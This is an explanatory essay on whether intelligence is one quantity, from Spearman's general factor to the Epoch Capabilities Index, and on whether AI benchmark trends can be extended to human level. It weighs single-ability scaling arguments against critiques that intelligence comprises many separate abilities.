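# Is intelligence one quantity, and can AI trends be extended to human level?

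## What it means to call intelligence one quantity

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) often treat intelligence as a single quantity. On this view, each AI model has some amount of it, newer models have more, and people have an amount too. A forecaster can then plot the models' results against time and extend the line to see when it reaches human level. Some critics answer that intelligence is many abilities, which need not improve together. Others argue that scientific research in particular requires abilities the trend lines leave out.

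Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether human intelligence is one quantity, and most of the vocabulary for discussing the question comes from them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) says that writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual work) have largely ignored the psychologists, who already had a definition of general intelligence.

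### Spearman's finding

The starting point is *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's standing at school with how finely they could tell apart musical tones, shades and weights. His main table covers only 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons. Its six measures are classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent, and the ability to tell two nearly equal tones apart.

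Spearman worked with correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1. At 1, two sets of scores rise together perfectly; at 0, they have no linear relation; below 0, high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Every pair in his table correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and tone discrimination. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all the tests in a set the positive manifold. They have since found it across many sets of tests and many populations, so the size of Spearman's class is no longer a reason to doubt it.

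Spearman also noticed that the correlations fell into a regular order. Whichever other subject he compared them with, classics came top, followed by French, English and mathematics. In *Factor Models*, a statistics textbook chapter, Shalizi (2016) gives a modern version of the reasoning Spearman built on this pattern. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all the tests share and a part peculiar to that test. Write w₁ for the correlation of test 1 with the shared part, w₂ for that of test 2, and so on. The correlation between tests 1 and 2, r₁₂, must then equal w₁ × w₂. So for any four tests, r₁₂ × r₃₄, r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ are all equal, since each is the product of the same four w's. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close for such a small class.

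Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open what this was and whether it was one function or several, and he wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted the law. Psychologists now speak of the general factor, or g, which is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the scores in a positive manifold.

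The strict version of the theory, in which tests share only one factor, did not last. On larger and more varied sets of tests, the equalities it predicts fail by more than chance allows, as Shalizi recounts, and psychologists responded by adding more factors. Spearman himself had seen some sign of this when he found that what two Latin exercises had in common overlapped only 74% with what two French exercises had in common, with the rest specific to each language. Current models put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability below it and narrow skills at the bottom, so accepting g in this sense includes accepting that people have many abilities.

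### Components, factors and shares of variance

Reports of a general factor, or g, usually state what percentage of the variance in intelligence tests it accounts for. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual range for humans as 40–60%. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Statisticians normally rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which gives five tests a total variance of 5.

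One way to summarise several test scores is a principal component, a weighted sum with weights chosen to capture as much of the scores' variance as possible. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the weights are equal because no test differs from the rest. The first component then captures a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, where the 1 is a test's correlation with itself and each 0.8 is its correlation with another test. That is 84% of the total variance of 5. The other four components capture 0.2 each.

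If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the total variance. If the correlations are 0.25, it accounts for 40%. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, it accounts for 20%, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. For tests that all correlate positively, the percentage therefore mostly reflects how strong the correlations are on average, and doesn't show what causes them.

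Factor analysis instead attributes the variance that tests share to a small number of unobserved abilities, and the rest to whatever is specific to each test, including noise. For the five tests above, a single factor that correlates with each test at about 0.89 reproduces every correlation between them, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. That factor accounts for 80% of the variance, compared with 84% for the principal component, which is a sum of actual scores and so includes some of each test's noise. The larger difference is that a factor model is a hypothesis about how the data arose and can fail to fit them, as Spearman's did, whereas a principal component can be computed for any data.

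If all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, algebra also guarantees a general factor, meaning a weighted sum with only positive weights that captures more variance than any other. Shalizi (2007), in the combative essay *g, a Statistical Myth*, tested how large this factor tends to be when the correlations are random. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average, well within the range for human tests. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, the figure fell to 29%. Strong positive correlations are therefore enough to produce a large first factor. Why real mental tests correlate positively still needs an explanation.

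### A summary or a cause

The general factor of intelligence, g, can be interpreted as a cause of test scores or as a statistical regularity in them, and the forecasting debate depends on which interpretation is right. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Factor-analysing the readings of several mediocre thermometers in different places yields a factor that corresponds to temperature, a real property that causes every reading. An economic index is also one number computed from many, but it reflects the fortunes of the companies without affecting them. Krakauer calls the first interpretation of g "psychological" and the second "psychometric".

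The difference matters to forecasters when they predict results on tests nobody has run yet. If g is like temperature, a rise in g means that scores on those tests will rise too. If g is like an index, the rise summarizes only the tests used to calculate it, and scores on other tests may not change.

There are at least two ways to get a positive manifold without a single cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in the 1910s that every test draws on a large sample of small, independent mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Shalizi simulated a version of this with 1,000 imaginary people, 2,766 independent abilities, and 11 tests that each added up several hundred of those abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard test for having a single factor. That percentage was unusually high, as the average over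 a thousand repetitions was 29%, but the simulation still shows that a general factor can appear where no general ability exists. Conway and colleagues defend a more psychological version of Thomson's idea, in which tests share several attention processes but no process enters into every test.

The other route is mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child to learn words. Van der Maas and colleagues model this with mathematics from ecology, where each ability grows towards its own ceiling and growth in the others adds to it. The ceilings are uncorrelated, so no single source makes one person better than another at everything, yet the abilities end up positively correlated. If every ability helps every other equally, the model implies exactly the same table of correlations as a one-factor model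 in which all tests reflect the factor equally, so no analysis of that table could distinguish the two models.

Defenders of g as a cause have better evidence than the correlations alone. Scores on g predict school achievement, job performance, health and longevity, and Krakauer cites work in which the g-factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Sampling theory also has trouble explaining why scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, since the two tasks look like they overlap heavily. But a good index would also predict outcomes and agree with other good indexes, even if it didn't measure a single cause. After a century of research, psychologists have reached no consensus on what g is physically or mentally, and van der Maas and colleagues allow that a common cause, sampling and mutualism may all contribute. Shalizi's claim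 is limited too. He argues that the correlations are no evidence of a common cause, but accepts that this doesn't prove there isn't one.

On either reading, a general factor describes only differences among the test-takers. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation, so that ability hardly shows up in human g, although it separates people from every other animal. Similarly, if all current AI models were equally poor at some task, their scores on it would not vary, and no factor computed from those scores could reflect the weakness.

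### Scales and the human mark

Spearman's school data were students' ranks in class. Ranks form an ordinal scale, which gives the order but not the size of the gaps, so the top student may be slightly or far ahead of the second. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, a unit is the same amount everywhere, so the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, which is necessary for "twice as much" to make sense.

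A forecaster needs at least an interval scale to extend a trend line. Suppose the best AI model scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years and people score 50. The line reaches the human score in two more years. Squaring every score gives 100, 400 and 900 for the models and 2,500 for people, and leaves every ranking unchanged. At the latest yearly gain of 500, the models now need a little over three more years to reach the human score. If the scores are only ordinal, the data don't favour either version, and the forecast date depends on how someone chose to number the scale.

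"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, the level of an expert in each field, such as a good chemist in chemistry and a good lawyer in law, or human performance on every task people do, including those that no test covers. No single person reaches expert level in every field. Published definitions differ along these lines. Krakauer describes one, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and another framework, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, that grades depth of performance separately from breadth across tasks. The choice matters a great deal for research, because average adults do no scientific research, and a model could match them on every test they take without anyone learning whether it can do any. Using a forecast of when AI will match average adults to draw conclusions about scientists changes the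 meaning of "human level".

### The forecasting argument in steps

The argument from trend lines to human-level AI has five steps. Its proponents rarely write all of them down, and different critics object to different steps.

1. **Scores move together.** An AI model that beats another on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, tends to beat it on others. Critics mostly grant the pattern and dispute what produces it. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and Krakauer points out that this alone would make scores correlate, with or without a shared mechanism.

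2. **One ability explains this.** Here the forecaster moves from g as a summary to g as a cause. People who hold that intelligence is many separate abilities reject the move, and Thomson's sampling and mutualism show that they can do so without denying a single correlation.

3. **That ability grows steadily.** A steady past is not enough, because the units must also keep their size as models improve. Single capability scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks, are attempts at such a scale. Whether anyone may extend a trend on it beyond the range of the data is a dispute of its own.

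4. **Humans sit at a point on its scale.** The objection is partly about which humans. It is also about shape: if models are far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, no one point on the models' scale represents a person.

5. **Reaching that point brings every human ability, research included.** Those who think that research needs unmeasured abilities attack this step. They point to how AI performs when it has to carry out an open-ended project, choose a question worth asking or design an experiment. The main reply is that these gaps are closing along with the rest.

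The last step depends heavily on the second. Even if scores correlate, the trend is smooth and people have a place on the scale, there may be no reason to expect research ability when the trend reaches human level, unless the scale measures a cause that research ability also depends on.

Whether intelligence is one quantity is a separate question from whether AI will reach human level, though the two are easily confused. If intelligence consists of many abilities, AI could still pass people at all of them, at different times, just as an athlete can become better than the average person at both sprinting and throwing. AI could also stop short of human level even if intelligence is a single quantity, because progress slowed or money ran out.

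If intelligence is many abilities, a forecaster has to predict when AI will reach human level in each one, instead of predicting a single date. AI can do everything people do only after the last of these dates, and a trend line that averages the abilities already measured is little help in predicting how late that might be.

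## The case for one general ability that scaling raises

People who extend a single trend line to human level argue that abilities need not be forecast separately. They point out that AI developers train one model to do arithmetic, translation and programming, and that a larger model is better at nearly everything. If one change raises so many abilities together, a forecaster may reasonably track them with one number.

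### Scaling

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This single objective rewards many abilities, because the text includes the results of using them. A model predicts the answer to a sum better if it can add, and it predicts the next word of a French translation better if it knows French.

In the 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve predictably with scale. They trained models of widely varying sizes and measured each one's error in predicting new text. Each tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used in training, cut that error by about 11%, as long as model size and data grew too.

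That matters to a forecaster mainly because lower error can bring new abilities. Later the same year, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, with some examples in the prompt but no further training. No version was trained specifically to add, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), almost always added two-digit numbers correctly. The next largest, with 13 billion, was right only about half the time.

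The amount of training data matters as much as model size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher but learned from more than four times as much text. It used about the same compute and did better on most tests. Epoch AI scores Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104 on its capability index, though with wide margins of error.

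These results are good evidence that one objective can produce many abilities. They are weaker evidence about tasks unlike anything in the training text, because the web contains many sums and translations. Arithmetic was therefore in GPT-3's training text, even though the model had no separate training in it.

The argument still has firm supporters. Epoch AI writes in its impact report for 2025 that, as it understands AI's path, "exponentially larger investments and inputs to development can lead to large advances". In an earlier study that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined.

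In late 2024, however, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In the announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI credits both pre-training, the older text-prediction stage, and reinforcement learning. It reports leading results in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. If scaling raises one general ability, we would expect one model to do well in all of these. But developers can now train a model on each kind of task, so breadth alone is weaker evidence of a general ability than it was in 2020.

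### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Anyone who thinks that a general ability is rising needs a way to measure it over several years, and single benchmarks rarely last that long. A very hard benchmark gives every early model zero, and an easy one gives every recent model nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark with one equation:

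score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it 95%. With a slope of 3, a model only one unit above the difficulty should score 95%. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a low slope, because scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability.

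Psychologists use much the same equation in item response theory to calculate a test-taker's chance of success on a task from the gap between their ability and the task's difficulty. They apply it to individual questions, whereas Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores on whole benchmarks because many developers publish nothing more detailed.

Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and relied on overlaps to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose model A has been tested only on an easy benchmark, scoring 88%, and model B only on a hard one, scoring 50%. A third model has been tested on both, scoring 95% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model is three units above the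 easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are four units apart. Model A is two units above the easy benchmark. Model B is level with the hard one, so it is four units above the easy one and two units more capable than A.

With real data the slopes are unknown too, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Epoch AI gives a model a general score only if it has results on at least four benchmarks.

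Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI therefore chooses two fixed points, as the Celsius scale did with the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory the ECI is an interval scale, but people dispute whether a one-point difference represents the same gap in capability everywhere on it.

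The equation does not include dates or compute, so it does not force capability to rise with either. It does assume that one number can describe each model's capability, and the results partly test that assumption. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. This is weaker evidence than predicting scores it had not been fitted to.

A better test uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between their combined capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and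 a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The combined score therefore contains information that most single benchmarks lack. However, the sample included both old, weak models and new, strong ones, and almost any measure of progress would do fairly well on such a sample.

The index can also test the scaling argument more directly, because some developers release the same design in several sizes. Meta released its first LLaMA models in four sizes in February 2023, and Epoch AI scores them 96, 100, 107 and 110, from smallest to largest. Across three generations of LLaMA, Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 of their units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 of those units apart and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.39 units is about 9 points. Each further 9 points would require another tenfold increase in compute if nothing else improved. Better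 training methods add perhaps another 0.3 units a year at constant compute, but the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

Ho and colleagues' results support the claim that one number summarises a good deal of the difference between models, and that compute raises it. They write that it is "of course not the case" that capability is one number, and that they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative. A common cause would produce this pattern, but so would many separate abilities that all benefit from the same larger training run.

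### The trend before and after 2024

Epoch AI draws its trend through the models that had the highest ECI score when they came out. The table gives some of them.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
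| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and that the best reasoning models have gained 14. Its earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. That analysis included models going back to December 2021, whose scores are very uncertain. The estimate of the earlier pace therefore depends on the method used, but the pace roughly doubles in both analyses.

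Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the latest record for which Epoch has published a figure. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports its score as 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the range. It was about six points above the trend's estimate, which is about five months of progress at the current pace. One model is not enough to show that the pace has changed again, as Bogaart and colleagues also say. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

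Epoch has also changed the statistical method behind the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a method that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average, so the trend does not depend on it.

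Supporters can fairly point out that the trend line has stayed close to straight for two years, across models from competing companies. But scaling alone doesn't determine its slope, which changed when developers changed how they trained models, possibly at a different time in each company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, breaks the record down by developer. OpenAI's pace about doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the industry's line looks smooth because one company took over the lead from another. If so, a forecaster who extends the line assumes either that this method will keep producing gains or that another will replace it in time.

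Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) raises a harder problem for the idea of one rising ability. Progress sped up with reasoning models on three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three lean towards mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and where computers can check answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress on it did not speed up. If reasoning training had raised one general ability, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

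### Humans and chimpanzees

Some people who expect AI to far exceed human ability don't base their case on intelligence being a single quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would threaten humanity's survival, say that intelligence is not a simple scalar, meaning a quantity that a single number can express. They make this point in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring more power, and that abilities can plateau.

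Yudkowsky and Soares argue that none of this protects humans from being surpassed. Animal intelligence isn't one number either, yet "humans are able to blow chimpanzees out of the water". Human intelligence has many limits, but people still reached the Moon. An AI could likewise be uneven and limited and still be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. Biological brains also have constraints that AI does not share, so they see no reason for progress to stop near the human range.

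This argument answers one common objection, that AI cannot greatly surpass humans because intelligence has many dimensions. Anyone who makes that objection has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees lends much less support to extending a trend line. It shows that a large gap between kinds of mind is possible, but not that current training methods lead to one, or when. It also does not show that the human advantage has one source. Much of what people can do and chimpanzees cannot depends on language and on knowledge that earlier generations wrote down, and no one person could have worked out a Moon landing alone. If a few special abilities made most of the difference, an AI without one of them might stay behind people in some important respect, however high its average score. Critics who think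 that research needs unmeasured abilities could use the same example to support their view.

### What one general ability would predict

If models have a single general ability, they should finish roughly in order of their general scores on an unusual test that no developer has trained for, whereas if they have many separate abilities, the order could change a good deal. The comparison should include models released within weeks of each other, because almost everyone expects newer models to beat much older ones, so that result would not favour any view. The test must be unusual because Thomson's overlapping processes would also produce the usual order on tests that resemble the old ones.

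Recent results fit the prediction only loosely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate combined index. Those two also lead Epoch's index. But GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on several newer tests, including scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and a trial robotics benchmark. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also beats Fable 5.2 on the robotics benchmark, 78 to 75, although it ranks below Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 on the combined index.

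Epoch's scores for separate fields show similar reversals. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an early general score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra performed like a model with a general score of 170 in mathematics, but like one with 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 performed like one with 167. Gaps of three or four points between a model's score in one field and its general score can reorder the leading models, which are often only a few points apart, but these gaps are small compared with the 48 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. A general score is therefore a good guide to which of two models will do better on a new task when their scores are far apart, but a poor one when their scores are close.

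EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice, which most benchmarks do not measure, by having them play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon were the first to improve substantially. The model with the record ECI score is among them, which fits the one-ability view. But if earlier models barely improved with practice while their general scores rose year after year, this ability did not rise in step with the rest, and a forecaster could not have predicted from the ECI alone when it would appear.

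## The case for many separate abilities

Critics who see intelligence as many abilities raise two independent objections to extending AI trends to human level. Philosophers argue that nobody can place all minds on one scale without arbitrary choices, so "human level" would have no definite position on a trend line. People who study benchmark data suspect that AI developers pay for each ability separately, and that scores for different abilities rise together only because spending on them does.

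### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence. In this model, every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, in one ranking, and AI moves up it from narrow systems such as chess programs, through human level, to superintelligence. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress, so even a forecast of exponential growth assumes a single quantity that grows.

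Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using human intelligence as the standard on several grounds. The standard shifts. People treated mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect until computers achieved it, and then decided that it showed little. The standard also favours whatever one species is good at. People learn languages easily but have a small working memory and reason poorly about abstract propositions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably also have general intelligence, aren't the standard instead.

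Chilson and Schwitzgebel's most serious complaint is that the mark is vague. Combining a system's test results into one score requires a list of every kind of task and a weight for each. They argue that for any such list and set of weights, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different score. An invented example shows how two such choices can reverse a ranking.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Dealing with people | Average if the three tests count equally | Average if technical and social skills count equally |
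|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 62.5 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 67.5 |

If mathematics, programming and dealing with people are weighted equally, system A scores higher overall than system B. But mathematics and programming are both technical skills, so someone could reasonably give them a quarter of the weight each and dealing with people half, and then B scores higher. The test results are the same either way, so more accurate testing would not settle which system is more intelligent.

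The ranking can reverse only because each system is better than the other at something. A third system that scored 95, 85 and 80 would beat both whatever the weights. Weights also matter less when abilities correlate strongly, since a system that leads on one test then usually leads on the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. So even if no scale is uniquely correct, sensible scales may mostly rank two AI models the same way. They are more likely to give conflicting rankings of a model and a person, whose strengths differ much more.

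Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems "savant systems" if they far exceed people in some abilities but lack others that normal adults have. Schneider counts today's chatbots among them. To make a chatbot perform like an ordinary adult, a developer would have to weaken some of its skills as well as improve others. Schneider therefore warns that AI may never go through a humanlike stage, and that anyone who expects one before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

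Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" and argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that an AI system lacks broad ability, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. Nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that the system has broad ability. The puzzle-solving that IQ tests measure may go along with other abilities in people, but the same might not be true of AI systems.

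### Gardner, Crane and the human evidence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence is real even in people, relying on the American psychologist Howard Gardner. Gardner argued in the 1980s that people are predisposed to perform a variety of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism for handling information. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists the seven "intelligences" he identified, partly from the structure of the brain: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, and the understanding of oneself and of other people.

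People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which would not happen if Gardner's intelligences were fully independent. Legg and Hutter wrote that his theory had caught the public imagination but that its lasting influence among professionals was uncertain. A weaker version, in which people have partly separate abilities, agrees with the hierarchy of abilities that most psychologists now accept. The correlations found in humans are a poor guide to AI, because a chess computer can beat grandmasters and do nothing else, and no person has such a narrow range of abilities.

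The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. He tells Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts in a particular context, so there is no hidden quantity that scientists could discover and use to rank people, machines and animals. If Crane is right, much talk of superintelligence is confused. But he accepts that there are facts about human cognitive capacities, and a forecaster can ask when AI will match those capacities without using the word "intelligence".

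### A formula for intelligence and its weights

Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and he cites the count of about 70 definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected. Legg and Hutter also tried to justify that assumption by defining intelligence as a measure of how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is anything the agent acts in that gives it rewards, such as a game that awards points for good moves.

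There are infinitely many possible environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. V is the total reward π can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Σ is the sum over every environment a computer could describe. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one millionth.

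Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that guess the simpler pattern, as people do. It also gives a low score to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which excelled in one fairly complex environment and was useless in the rest. A very simple program that records which actions earned rewards and repeats them would score higher.

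No one can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Other critics reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees that intelligence is linked to good decisions but finds no reason to use Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

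A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess has a very short description. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can often ignore such a constant, but here the length is an exponent, so a 20-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

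Hutter himself helped to show how much the choice of weights can distort the scores. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any rule for choosing actions that a computer can follow, however foolish, and choose weights that strongly favour one environment. That environment gives the usual rewards while an agent obeys the rule, and none after it first disobeys. With suitable weights of this kind, even a foolish rule scores close to the maximum. Under other weights, AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original ones, scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

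They chose these weights to cause trouble, and a more natural programming language might rank agents sensibly. But the weights depend on the language, and they report that nobody has found a principled way to choose one. Legg has since worked with a Google DeepMind group on a framework that draws on psychology and neuroscience to describe what AI systems can do in relation to human cognitive abilities (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). This framework is more practical than the formula, but it returns to the human standard that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider unprincipled.

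### Mitchell on what scores measure

The invented table is based on the assumption that a score of 80 in programming means the same thing for both systems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions such assumptions. In an essay about her NeurIPS 2025 conference keynote, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she says that most benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't accurately measure the general ability they are supposed to. A test that works for people can give misleading results for an AI model, because the model may have memorised similar questions or found a shortcut.

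Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts in how people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, solve puzzles. In each puzzle, coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The group asked solvers to state the rule as well as give the answer. Among correct answers, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the models' other correct answers, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was meant to test. A solver with an unintended rule may fail on a new puzzle where that rule and the intended one give different answers, so solvers with equal scores can differ in ability. Newer models may well state the intended rule more often than o3, but a higher score alone wouldn't show that they do.

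In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), a report on a working group she helped to convene, Mitchell says that cognitive scientists see intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". In their view, it also includes learning from other people, seeing how tasks fit together and acting in the physical world. Cognitive scientists mostly work without a single definition and compare abilities by experiment. In August, Mitchell said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that there were still no adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

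Mitchell doesn't think that people are very general either. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she says that individuals are good at certain things, and that human generality comes more from living among others than from individual intelligence. Anyone who wants to mark human level on a chart therefore also has to choose whether to measure people alone or with the support of others. A scientist working alone can do far less than the same scientist with colleagues, a library and a laboratory, and an AI model might match the first long before the second.

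### Deep and contingent worlds

The practical objection to the trend line applies under any definition of intelligence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Developers do all of that work because their customers want models that can do many things.

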